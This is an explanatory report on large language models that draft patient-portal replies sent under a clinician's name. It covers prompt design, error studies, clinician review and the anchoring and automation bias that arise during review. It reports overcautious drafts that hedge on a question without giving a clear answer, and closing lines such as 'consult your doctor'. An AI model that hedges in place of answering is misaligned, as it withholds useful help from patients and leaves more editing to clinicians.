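# How an AI drafting messages sent under a clinician's name should handle uncertainty

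## How AI drafts of replies to patients are produced, reviewed and signed

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients read their medical records and write to the people who treat them. Many hospitals now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to draft the replies. The reviewer, who is a clinician or another member of staff, reads each draft, edits or discards it, and sends a reply under a clinician's name. That clinician is the signer, and is usually also the reviewer.

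Uncertainty is hard to express in these drafts because they are written in the signer's voice. Patients attribute the wording to the doctor, so whether the model includes or omits "probably" changes how confident the doctor seems.

### Why hospitals turned to drafting

Nearly 90% of US health systems offer a patient portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Patients use it to ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results, and their messages arrive in an inbox inside the electronic health record. Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of these records, calls the inbox In Basket. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The live pilots among them ran mainly in Epic, so most of what researchers know about drafting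 in live use comes from Epic's software.

The pressure came from the growing number of patient messages. Long, McAdams-DeMarco and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Patient Portal Messages, Office Visits, and Telephone Encounters*, analysed 140 million patient records from US hospitals and clinics that use Epic. Patients wrote 0.99 messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%, according to HealthDay's *Patient Portals Now Routine Part of Health Care* (2026). Other work did not fall enough to compensate. Telephone calls fell only 6% over the same years, and office visits returned to between two and three per patient a year, according to the research team's release, NYU Langone Health's *Digital Health Tools Are Reshaping Healthcare*.

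At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, requests for medical advice through the patient portal grew from 172,530 in December 2023 to 268,087 in December 2025, according to *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026), a slide presentation by one of Emory's directors of patient care services. Guo and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,700 physicians in which medical-advice messages were associated with significantly more after-hours work.

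Hospitals tried other remedies before AI drafting or alongside it. They set up administrative teams and trained software to sort messages by urgency. US Medicare also began to pay for some exchanges that take a clinician more than five minutes over seven days. Unlike these measures, AI drafting was meant to help clinicians write the replies.

### From the patient's message to the sent reply

For example, a patient on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, writes through the portal to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for knee pain. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and together with lisinopril it can reduce kidney function, so the answer depends partly on how well her kidneys work. The last kidney test in her record is 14 months old.

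The system first sorts her message by category. When the university hospital in Groningen tested such a system in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo put each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes that system, in which each category had its own fixed prompt, the text that instructs the model. In May 2025, Emory moved to a scheme with 16 categories, and one message can fall into several of them. The ibuprofen question would presumably count as a medication message and perhaps also as a request for advice.

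The software then assembles the prompt, which at Emory is built from short pieces called snippets. An instruction snippet pairs a condition with an action or gives an order such as "Be brief." A data snippet pulls one item out of the record, such as the patient's name, and labels it for the model. For a message about changing a drug dose after a test result, the software collects the snippets for both medications and results. The data vary by site. Groningen's prompts included the patient's name, age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists data available when the model drafts at Stanford Health Care, including the patient's name, the department, the last clinic note and the earlier messages in the thread.

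Next the model generates the draft. Groningen used GPT-4 in 2024. Emory has used several OpenAI models since the summer of 2024 and moved to GPT-5.1 in April 2026. Emory's original prompt instructed the model to write as a provider in the department who is "well acquainted with the patient". It also instructed the model not to tell patients that they will talk to their provider, since the provider is the one sending the message. When a patient wanted symptoms or a diagnosis explained, the prompt called for a very brief response followed by three asterisks, a crude but transparent way to mark what the clinician should fill in. GPT-4o sometimes produced a draft containing only the asterisks, a fault that Emory did not see with GPT-4.1.

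The upgrade to GPT-5.1 matters more for uncertainty. The new model's drafts ran long, ended more often with requests for follow-up, and tended to add advice in case symptoms got worse. According to Snider, the prompt now instructs the model not to request additional information or include precautionary advice about urgent care unless another instruction explicitly calls for it. Doctors ordinarily handle uncertainty in part by asking questions and telling patients what to watch for, and Emory's drafts now do neither by default, though it is easy to see why a busy clinic would want this. A hospital could write a snippet that restores the questions for certain messages, such as those about painkillers from patients on blood pressure drugs. Without one, the reviewer has to add them by hand.

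The reviewer opens the patient's message, sees the draft with it, and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank reply. Groningen's version made it impossible to send a draft straight to the patient. BJC HealthCare and Washington University in St. Louis also require a clinician to approve each draft, according to a manager quoted by WashU. In published pilots, the share of cases in which reviewers used the draft ranged from about an eighth at one hospital to more than half at another, though the pilots counted use in different ways.

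One exchange from Groningen illustrates what editing involves. A patient who had recently had norovirus asked when to do a stool test. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending the sample after that. The doctor's reply began with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, named the test, and explained the next step if the value came back high. The draft was reasonable but lacked the doctor's plan, which a prompt could have supplied only if somebody had already written it down.

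Who reviews a draft depends on how the hospital routes its messages. Emory sends them to shared departmental pools, and lets physicians, advanced practice providers and nurses use drafts once they have completed a training course, passed a quiz and attested that they understand the limits of AI. If a patient mentions symptoms that need further investigation, Emory's staff must telephone the patient. They write only if nobody answers, and then only a brief request to call back or take emergency action. Whoever signs a written reply is responsible for it.

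### Epic's tool in late 2026

Epic introduced the drafting tool in English in 2023 as Augmented Response Technology, or ART. A Spanish version followed in 2025, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai Medical Center 1st to roll out Epic's Spanish-language AI tool* names the Miami hospital as one of the first to use it. Art is now also Epic's name for its whole set of AI functions for clinicians, including visit notes, chart summaries and messages. It also drafts messages that patients haven't asked for. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, it writes a first version of the note that explains a lab or imaging result, and the clinician edits it. In October 2026 Epic opened its AI tools to information from other companies' apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Drafts could then draw on more information, but only where a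 hospital connects something useful.

Current use of the drafting function alone is hard to quantify. More than 85% of Epic's customers use some Epic AI, according to Epic's *Real Results, Right Now*, but that figure covers everything from billing to note-taking. Outsiders also have trouble learning exactly how the tool works, because Epic keeps its detailed documentation behind a customer login, and an agreement with the company barred Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues from publishing their prompts. Emory's slides are therefore valuable, but they describe one customer's set-up, and other hospitals may have written different instructions.

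### What the prompt leaves out

A prompt includes only part of the patient's record and can omit the one fact that matters. Neither the Groningen nor the Stanford list of inputs mentions laboratory values, though both lists are only examples and the last clinic note might quote a result. The ibuprofen question could therefore reach the model with lisinopril on the medication list but no kidney test result. The model could then write a fluent reply with no sign that there was a test date to check.

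Drafting models cannot access some of the information that replies depend on. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) compared Epic's drafts at the Mayo Clinic with drafts from two systems that Mayo runs itself, using messages sent between November 2025 and March 2026. They had to exclude messages that depended on an attached image or document, or on earlier communication that the models could not access. Patients often send such messages, so the results cover only messages that are easier in this respect.

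The comparison suggests that the choice of data matters, although even a better search cannot return the result of a test that nobody has done. In Mayo's own systems, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searches the hospital-wide record and a separate radiotherapy database, and a second model (GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes the reply from the search results. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. On a five-point scale of overall quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, against 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini. As the messages got harder, completeness also fell much more steeply in Epic's drafts than in those from the other two systems. The fuller record may not explain the whole gap, because the systems also used different models and prompts, and Mayo's prompts had fewer restrictions.

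### Four sources of doubt

The ibuprofen question contains several kinds of uncertainty, and they call for different responses.

A fact may be missing from the patient's record. For example, if a patient's kidney function was last measured 14 months ago, someone has to order a new blood test or decide that the old result will do. Other facts are in the record but were left out of the AI's prompt, and the reviewer can find these in a few seconds by opening the chart.

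Only the patient knows how many tablets she means to take and for how many days, whether she has already been taking them, and whether she has been vomiting or drinking too little, which would make the combination harder on her kidneys. Somebody has to ask her about these things. At Vanderbilt Health, an optional assistant in the portal asks patients a few follow-up questions before they send a medical question, then drafts a fuller message for them to check. Patients can decline the questions and send their original wording.

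Medicine has not settled some questions. Doctors agree that long courses of ibuprofen are a bad idea for many people on lisinopril, but they have no exact figure for the risk of a few low doses in someone with healthy kidneys. Two careful doctors might give this patient different advice. The Mayo ratings give some indication of how common such differences are. The six clinicians could consult the same records, yet their agreement on whether a draft was correct was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement surely comes from rating habits, since the clinicians often differed by no more than one point out of five. Cao and colleagues also suspect that clinicians vary in how certain they want to be before they answer a patient at all.

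Finally, the model may be wrong even when the record is complete and the medicine is clear. In the Mayo study, one Gemini 2.5 Pro draft included medication information that was not in the patient's chart. The equivalent here would be a sentence assuring the patient that her recent kidney test was normal when her chart contained no such result, worded no differently from an accurate statement.

Hedging words such as "may" or "possibly" don't show why a statement is uncertain. "Ibuprofen may not be safe for you" could mean that her test is old, that her dose is unknown, that the evidence is thin, or that the model has little information. The reviewer cannot tell whether to order a test, write back with a question, or look something up. Some of Epic's drafts at Mayo had a related fault in that they discussed an uncertain question without giving a clear answer. Cao and colleagues think this may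 reflect caution about unsupported advice, but it made the drafts less helpful to patients and gave clinicians more to edit.

Three more terms help explain how uncertainty can get lost between the model and the clinician who signs. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model marks a hundred statements as 90% certain, about ninety of them are true. Anchoring means letting a first answer sway a later judgment. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. If the draft says that a week of ibuprofen is fine, a reviewer who sends it without opening the chart shows automation bias. The reviewer is anchored if they open the chart and notice the 14-month-old test, but still allow the full week because it was already in the draft.

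## What goes wrong in the drafts

The best-known figure for dangerous drafts, about 7%, comes from a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a short medical scenario and a question about a symptom. An oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each question, and six radiation oncologists judged how each draft could harm the patient if sent unedited.

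Each doctor assessed 26 drafts. Of the 100 drafts, 56 went to two doctors and 44 to one, making 156 assessments. In 11 of these (7.1%) the doctor saw a risk of severe harm, and in one more (0.6%) a risk of death. An earlier version of the paper, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), reported that the doctors rated 82% of drafts safe and found 58% acceptable without edits.

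Hu and colleagues describe the result as 7% of replies, but it is 7% of assessments, so a draft that alarmed two doctors counts twice. The 12 alarms could have come from between six and twelve drafts. If one alarmed doctor is enough to call a draft dangerous, 6% to 12% of drafts were dangerous.

Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. Errors of medical knowledge contributed less. The drafts averaged 169 words, against 34 for the doctors' own replies, yet they less often included an instruction to come in or a description of what the clinician would do next. The extra length was mostly education, self-care advice and what to do if things changed.

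Because GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers, the messages may have been tidier than real ones. Cancer patients also have more emergencies than most people who write to a clinic. So the rate in an ordinary practice could be higher or lower.

General questions produce far fewer potentially harmful answers, even in the same specialty. Yalamanchili, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of Large Language Model Responses to Radiation Oncology Patient Care Questions*, gave ChatGPT 115 questions from the websites of professional societies. Only two answers had any potential for harm, one slight and one moderate. The questions weren't about a particular patient, so ChatGPT couldn't misjudge how urgent a case was or get a patient's record wrong.

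### Faults in real primary care drafts

Ohio State University's medical centre tested Epic's tool, then running on GPT-3.5, on real messages between September 2023 and April 2024. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) analysed 201 of the resulting drafts in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*. Analysts had chosen the patients' messages for variety and had already revised the prompts several times. Two primary care physicians marked what each draft did well and badly.

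They found only strengths in 53 of the 201 drafts, only faults in 55, and both in the other 93. About 74% of the drafts therefore had at least one fault. This figure isn't comparable with the 7% from Boston, because a fault could be as small as an awkward expression of sympathy.

Faults in the information matter more. The physicians found them in 89 drafts. The most common fault, in 58 drafts, was not addressing what the patient wanted to know. For example, one patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information about donating blood. In 32 drafts, the model made wrong assumptions about how the clinic works. In 21, or roughly one in ten of all the drafts, the information was wrong. Some drafts had several of these faults, and a fault counted if either physician marked it.

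The two physicians saw only the patient's message and the draft, not the chart, and assumed that any chart data in the draft was accurate. A reviewer with some knowledge of medicine and the clinic could therefore notice every fault they counted without opening the chart. But the physicians could not detect a plausible sentence that the chart contradicted.

### Causes, and what a reviewer can see

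A Stanford team has since built a detailed taxonomy of errors in drafts. Whether a reviewer can spot an error from the draft alone depends largely on its cause.

Errors about the patient's record are the hardest to see because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. In 2024 Vinay Reddy, a family doctor at UNC Health, described a draft with a false assurance that the patient had received a hepatitis B vaccine. The model had no access to her vaccination records, according to Futurism.

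Ohio State's settings show how easily a prompt can omit relevant information. For general messages, the model received the patient's name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. For clerical messages, a category that included medication requests, it also received the medication list and test results. The results went back just 2,922 hours, or about four months. If the patient who asked about ibuprofen had written to that clinic, the prompt would have omitted her 14-month-old kidney test, and it would have included her lisinopril only if the software had classified her question as clerical.

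Wider access to the record helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the Mayo Clinic comparison, Cao and colleagues describe a man with prostate cancer for whom drafts from Epic, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all recommended repeating his PSA test, a blood test used to follow the disease, every six months. The advice looks reasonable but was wrong for his situation, and two of the three systems gave it despite being able to search his full record.

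A model can also distort what it finds in a record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a 2026 study of AI chart summaries, ten physicians complained of missing or confusing information more often than invented information. But one summary described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe". A reviewer who hasn't read the original note cannot spot a one-word change like that, or tell that "possible" was dropped before a diagnosis.

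When only the patient has the missing fact, the draft should contain a question. One patient at Ohio State requested a particular blood test, and the draft agreed, although the physicians thought the case needed more history and evaluation first. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a study from Dartmouth, also found that models were weakest at asking patients for more information. GPT-3.5's questions at Ohio State were often redundant or beside the point. The physicians marked poor questions in 60 drafts and useful ones in 43.

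A missing question is harder for a reviewer to catch than a bad one, because every sentence in the draft may be correct. In the ibuprofen case, the reviewer would have to think of asking about dose and dehydration unprompted, while reading a reply that already seems finished.

Sometimes even the sender's identity is unclear to the model. Parents often send messages about their teenage children, who have a right to keep some of their care private from their parents. Gabriel Tse and colleagues at Stanford tested GPT-4 on 300 messages about patients aged 12 to 17. Two paediatricians reviewed the replies, and a third settled disagreements. Parents or guardians had written 213 of the messages, and the reviewers could not tell who had sent another 52. The model recognised 76% of the parents and guardians, according to Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality*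 (2024), and so missed about 50.

Two of the replies gave the caregiver confidential information they had not asked for. That is under 1% of replies, but Tse pointed out that health systems handle thousands of messages a week. With only two cases, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. A reviewer can catch such a breach only if they notice that a parent wrote the message and remember which facts the teenager wants kept private.

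GPT-4 seems to have been capable of better. In *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 both to draft a reply and to identify who had written the message. On 2,088 messages from teenagers' own accounts, it caught 98% of those a parent had written, but it also mistook about 11% of the teenagers for parents. The two studies used different messages, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap, but asking the model who the sender is takes very little effort.

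Clinic staff can easily spot errors about local practice that an outsider would almost certainly miss. One of the two faulty answers to the website questions, about preparing for radiotherapy, left out the small tattoos that staff use to line up the beam. Departments differ in whether they use them. Similarly, a reply about ibuprofen could invite the patient to drop in for a blood test at a clinic that requires an appointment. Practices also differ over who may answer which questions. In the Mayo comparison, the one nurse among the raters frequently commented that someone needed to discuss a reply with the treating physician before sending it. Lee and colleagues think a prompt with more detail about local procedures could fix some of these errors, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

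Incorrect medical information is the error people usually expect from AI, and a knowledgeable reviewer can catch it from the draft alone. One Gemini 2.5 Pro draft at Mayo included unnecessary advice to fast before a PSA test. Following it would only have meant missing breakfast, but the same kind of mistake about a drug dose could cause real harm. ChatGPT's other faulty answer to the website questions was that patients feel no pain during radiosurgery because it is non-invasive, which is wrong for patients who need a metal frame fixed to the head. A specialist would spot the omission immediately, but a staff member in a shared message pool might not.

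A draft that misreads urgency can be dangerous even when all its facts are right. Suppose a patient on chemotherapy writes that she has a temperature and feels shivery. A draft that gives sound general advice about rest and fluids and invites her to call if the fever lasts could delay urgent care by hours. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the draft with her message, provided they judge how urgent the message is before reading the draft. If the patient doesn't mention the chemotherapy, the reviewer needs the chart as well.

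### Why raters have also found drafts as good as clinicians' replies

Many studies have had much more favourable results. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison at NYU in late 2023. Sixteen primary care physicians rated 175 drafts that GPT-4 had produced through Epic's standard prompts and 169 replies from physicians, nurses and other staff, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale for the quality of the information, the drafts averaged 3.53 and the human replies 3.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drafts did better on communication style, averaging 3.70 against 3.38. The physicians preferred 69% of the drafts and 65% of the human replies to a blank page.

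This can be true alongside the Boston and Ohio State results mainly because of the choice of messages. Small and colleagues left out any message whose reply the raters could not judge without outside information, such as a laboratory value or the name of a medication. They dropped 53 of 112 messages for the first survey and 146 of 464 for the second, about a third in all. This was a sensible way to make the ratings fair, but it removed the ibuprofen question and most others like it, and the raters could not have caught an invented vaccination either.

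A few dangerously bad drafts also barely change an average. If 7 drafts in 100 deserved a score of 1 instead of 4, the average would fall by only 0.21 points. Individual scores at NYU varied so much that a study of that size would more likely than not have missed such a drop. The comments did contain traces of the problem. Six of the 33 drafts that scored badly for information drew complaints about insensitivity to clinical urgency.

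The human replies did not set a high standard either. The raters would rather have started from a blank page than from about a third of them, and when they marked one down for its information, it was usually for being incomplete. Clinicians write these messages in a hurry, and some sound curt, while language models produce warm sentences easily. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that AI expressed more empathy by about one standard deviation, which is a very large difference. Warmth is valuable to patients, but a warm reply can still rely on an out-of-date kidney test.

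Finally, raters can call a draft useful and still find fault with it. At Ohio State, the two physicians would have used all or part of 57% of the drafts for general messages and 45% of those for clerical ones, though about three-quarters of all drafts had a fault. Guo and colleagues likewise found that, across the wider literature, raters often judged drafts to be at least as good as clinicians' replies, but clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit them.

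Results also vary with the difficulty of the message. In studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, two specialists judged GPT-4's answers appropriate and complete for all 20 simple questions about vein disease, but for only 75% of 20 complex ones. Five urologists found 47% of GPT-3.5's replies to 100 requests for medical advice acceptable. In dermatology, raters preferred the physicians' replies over GPT-3.5's in most cases, even for empathy.

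### Disagreement among raters, and newer models

All of these numbers depend on clinicians' judgments, which vary widely. At NYU, agreement on whether a reply was usable was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so one physician's opinion barely predicted another's. The Boston oncologists agreed little more when they wrote their own replies, averaging 0.10 on what to include, where 0 is chance.

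Doctors are no more consistent when they judge harm. Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, asked 12 physicians whether the models' answers to 66 questions from clinicians could hurt a patient. Agreement was 0.09, and no answer was judged harmful by a majority. The Boston figure is based on the judgments of one or two doctors per draft, so most doctors on a larger panel might have judged some of the 12 flagged drafts harmless. Those drafts could still be unsafe, since a lone objector may be the only one who noticed the problem. Some of the disagreement must also come from questions that have no settled medical answer.

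The evidence is also limited by the age of the models tested. The Boston, NYU and paediatric results all come from GPT-4, and Ohio State's come from the older GPT-3.5. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a somewhat later test of public chatbots, which answer patients directly with no chart and no reviewer. Physicians evaluated 888 answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 to 222 questions, and judged between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the model. Those chatbots have since had several successors too.

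The Mayo comparison is the most recent evidence on actual drafts, and it is partly encouraging. Raters thought about 70% of the drafts from the two in-house systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. But the gap was smaller for correctness than for completeness or empathy, and Cao and colleagues did not check every draft for clinical errors, so their study provides no error rate. The comparison may also have slightly favored the in-house systems, because one draft used information that entered the record only after the patient had written. Newer models will probably make fewer medical mistakes and may judge urgency better. But they still can't report a kidney test that is missing from the prompt, and reviewers have less reason to look for it when the draft is more fluent.

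## What clinicians do with the drafts and which errors they let through

Whether a faulty draft harms anyone depends on what the reviewer does with it, and reviewers ignore most drafts. In an early live pilot at Stanford Health Care in July and August 2023, GPT-4 drafted replies for 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and advanced practice providers. For five weeks, they could start a reply from a draft or from a blank page. On average, they started from the draft for 20% of the replies where one was available.

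That average gives a pharmacist who sent 30 replies the same weight as a nurse who sent 250. Across all replies, clinicians chose the draft only about 14% of the time, or fewer than nine times per clinician in five weeks. In primary care, average use was 44% among clinical pharmacists and 15% among physicians and advanced practice providers. Stanford counted a draft as used when somebody clicked "start with draft". This included drafts that clinicians then rewrote entirely, but excluded cases where they read the draft and typed the same advice on a blank page.

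The drafts saved no time at Stanford. Clinicians took an average of 260 seconds to read and answer a message before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the 73 who answered surveys before and after reported less strain. Their task-load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work-exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4. Editing may well be less tiring than composing, even when it takes as long. But fewer than nine drafts in five weeks is very little help to explain such a large drop, unless the people who answered the surveys used the drafts much more than the rest. Stanford had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from the tool's novelty.

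*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) followed 122 primary care physicians at the University of California San Diego in 2023 as Epic's drafts became available. The team randomly assigned the 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later. For comparison, the other 70 physicians worked without drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, but did not significantly change writing time.

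Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians may have spent some of the extra reading time looking for invented information. In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, and five seconds is too short to read a 100-word draft, let alone check it. But the recorded times may not include all the checking. Physicians could continue reading after they had started the reply, and the clock restarted each time they selected the message, so it may have missed time they spent in the chart.

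Two of the San Diego exchanges show how much a careful reviewer changes. In both, the physician kept the draft's pleasantries almost word for word but replaced its decisions. One patient wrote that their knee was better but their elbow hurt. The draft said that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee, then wrote that x-rays were unlikely to help unless there had been an injury, and that an examination should come first. Another patient wanted a different dose of a drug that had caused a lot of weight loss. The draft offered to prescribe it and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician called the dose fairly high and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. The draft also promised to check the records for any lab tests that were due. The physician had already checked, and said that none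 were needed before the next visit.

Use of the drafts varied widely in other pilots. In Colorado, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In a year-long pilot of GPT-4 drafts that began in August 2023 with 323 clinicians and support staff, use reached 38%. Users saved an average of 13 seconds per message, and most of that saving went to support staff.

At NYU Langone Health, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they saw between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). As the hospital refined its prompts, use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, who preferred short drafts. The median turnaround was about 7% shorter with a draft (331 seconds, compared with 355 without), according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

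NYU's system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that got no response. Many of those messages presumably didn't need one, because the patient was only saying thank you or because staff telephoned instead. Someone still had to look at those drafts or learn to ignore them. The researchers estimated that reviewing a draft increases the time spent on a message by 135%, according to TechTarget. That estimate is shaky, because audit logs don't record whether a clinician read an unused draft.

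The largest dataset comes from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced Epic's drafts across the organisation in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Researchers analysed 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent between March 2023 and May 2025. After the rollout, turnaround was 8.6% longer overall but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

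Drafts did not reduce after-hours work at Columbia overall, though they seem to have changed which messages clinicians answered after hours. When a question about test results arrived during the day, clinicians who used a draft were 3.67 percentage points less likely to answer it after hours. When a message arrived outside working hours, they were 4.52 points more likely to answer it then. These results changed with the definition of working hours, so they are tentative. If they are right, having a draft encourages some doctors to reply from home in the evening, when they may be less inclined to open the chart.

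### Clinicians choose which drafts to use

Columbia's two figures can both be true because clinicians choose when to use a draft. Suppose drafts save no time, and clinicians answer simple messages in two hours and complicated ones in ten. If they use drafts only for the simple messages, replies that began as drafts will still arrive 80% sooner than the others.

The 8.6% increase comes from comparing the months before the rollout with the months after, and other things may also have changed, such as staffing or the number of messages. Reading unwanted drafts may have slowed people down, as the San Diego trial would suggest, but the Columbia data can't isolate that effect. A hospital that persuaded its doctors to use more drafts should not expect replies to come 29.5% sooner, because the extra drafts would be ones the doctors had so far thought not worth using.

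Selection also affects which errors reach patients. In a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, 20 have a fault that any clinician would notice on reading them, and 10 others read well but contradict the patient's chart. Reviewers reject the 20 and choose from the remaining 80 by how good they look. Ten of those 80, or 12.5%, contradict the chart, compared with 10% of the original set. Reviewers can therefore reject most drafts and still send messages that contradict the chart at the original rate or a slightly higher one.

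Clinicians can do better than this if they mostly use drafts for messages where the chart hardly matters, such as a question about parking, and some surely do. But one physician in San Diego commented that they used drafts most when covering for colleagues, because they knew those patients less well and didn't need to write such a personal reply. It's understandable to want help then, but a covering doctor is poorly placed to be the only check on a draft. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years might remember that she never had a hepatitis B vaccine, while a covering doctor would have to look it up.

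Another San Diego physician strongly recommended the tool but worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". The pilots could not measure whether that worry was justified, because they recorded clicks, seconds, characters and survey answers, none of which show when a reviewer has missed a wrong sentence. The patient may never find out about the error either.

### Editing is a different task from writing

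A doctor editing a draft doesn't have to work out what to tell the patient, as they would when writing from scratch. They only have to decide whether the draft is wrong enough to change, so they can approve one that doesn't match what they would have written.

Suppose a draft tells the patient on lisinopril that she can take ibuprofen for five days. One doctor would have said three days and another seven, but neither thinks five is dangerous, so both leave it. In general, reviewers send the draft's number if it is close enough to the one they would have given. Doctors who would have given different advice now send the same advice, which comes from the model. This is anchoring, although no reviewer has necessarily made a mistake.

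The tolerance *t* probably depends on how much work a change would take. Poursoltan and colleagues studied physicians' edits to AI-written messages. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients were associated with*, reports that messages with edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message. Scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A tired reviewer therefore has the strongest incentive to skip edits to clinical interpretation, which are the ones that need a doctor.

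Automation bias acts earlier than anchoring, before the reviewer has formed an opinion that could differ from the draft. Some clinicians at Stanford may have found it hard to avoid reading the draft before forming their own opinion. One complained of having to read it before starting on the patient's request, just to find out whether it was appropriate.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, observed this in an experiment at Sankara Eye Hospital in India. In June and July 2025, nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, taken from a chatbot for patients. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third typed instructions for GPT-4o to revise the draft. This produced 432 answers.

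The surgeons changed 34 of 144 drafts (23.6%) when they could edit them directly, and 35.4% when they could give instructions. The 23.6% seems low compared with live pilots, where Guo and colleagues found that clinicians nearly always had to edit. But the surgeons were answering general questions with no particular patient behind them, so they had no name to correct, history to mention or chart to check.

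One surgeon left unchanged a GPT-4o draft that told patients to wait "1 week" after surgery before taking a head bath (washing their hair). He would have said two weeks, but he left it because the answer was "not completely wrong". Others said they often skipped corrections of this kind. A colleague worried that the drafts could "manipulate our thinking" over time.

Anchoring seems a better name for this case than automation bias, the term Sharma and colleagues use, because the surgeon knew his own view and had noticed that the draft differed from it. A reminder to read more carefully would therefore not have changed his answer.

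It is also unclear whether the surgeon was wrong to leave the interval as drafted. Surgeons differ about such intervals, and another participant pointed out that a hospital would want all its doctors to give patients the same one. That might well make patients less confused, but a hospital that wants a standard normally asks its surgeons to agree on one, and here the standard was whatever GPT-4o happened to write. If the surgeon had a good reason for two weeks, such as a higher rate of infection among his patients, the reply gave a different interval without anybody discussing the change.

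### Which edits the surgeons made

The surgeons caught several medical errors. GPT-4o answered no when asked whether doctors put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One surgeon corrected this to yes. Another instructed the model to remove the first sentence, which removed the false statement but left the patient's question without a direct answer. GPT-4o also told patients to fast for six hours before the operation. One surgeon flagged this as wrong because the operation normally needs only local anaesthesia and two hours of fasting.

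When editing the drafts directly, the surgeons made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but added new content to only 14 answers. This was partly because the drafts were long and already covered most of what the surgeons wanted. But adding is also harder than deleting, because a clinician first has to notice that something is missing. One surgeon disliked direct editing because a new sentence had to match the draft's style, and finding a place for it took time and thought.

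A doctor who writes a reply from scratch has to work out what the answer depends on. In the ibuprofen case, that doctor might be more likely to think of the patient's kidneys than a doctor editing a draft.

Some of the deletions removed expressions of uncertainty. The surgeons almost always cut closing lines such as "consult your doctor", and one complained that AI is "overly cautious and ambivalent". He said the answer to a patient who asks about swimming should be a definite no for the first month. He is right about that question, since a hedge there gives the patient no information. But a reviewer who gets used to deleting empty cautions might also delete one that reflects a real gap in the information, such as "This depends on your kidney function", because it looks much like boilerplate, especially at the end of a long draft.

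Review times also suggest which errors get through. The surgeons took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 27.9 seconds when they had a draft they could edit directly. But the drafts they did edit took 50.2 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. These figures imply that an unchanged draft took about 21 seconds, which is enough time to read a question and a short paragraph about cataract surgery but would rarely be enough to also open the patient's chart and look for a test result.

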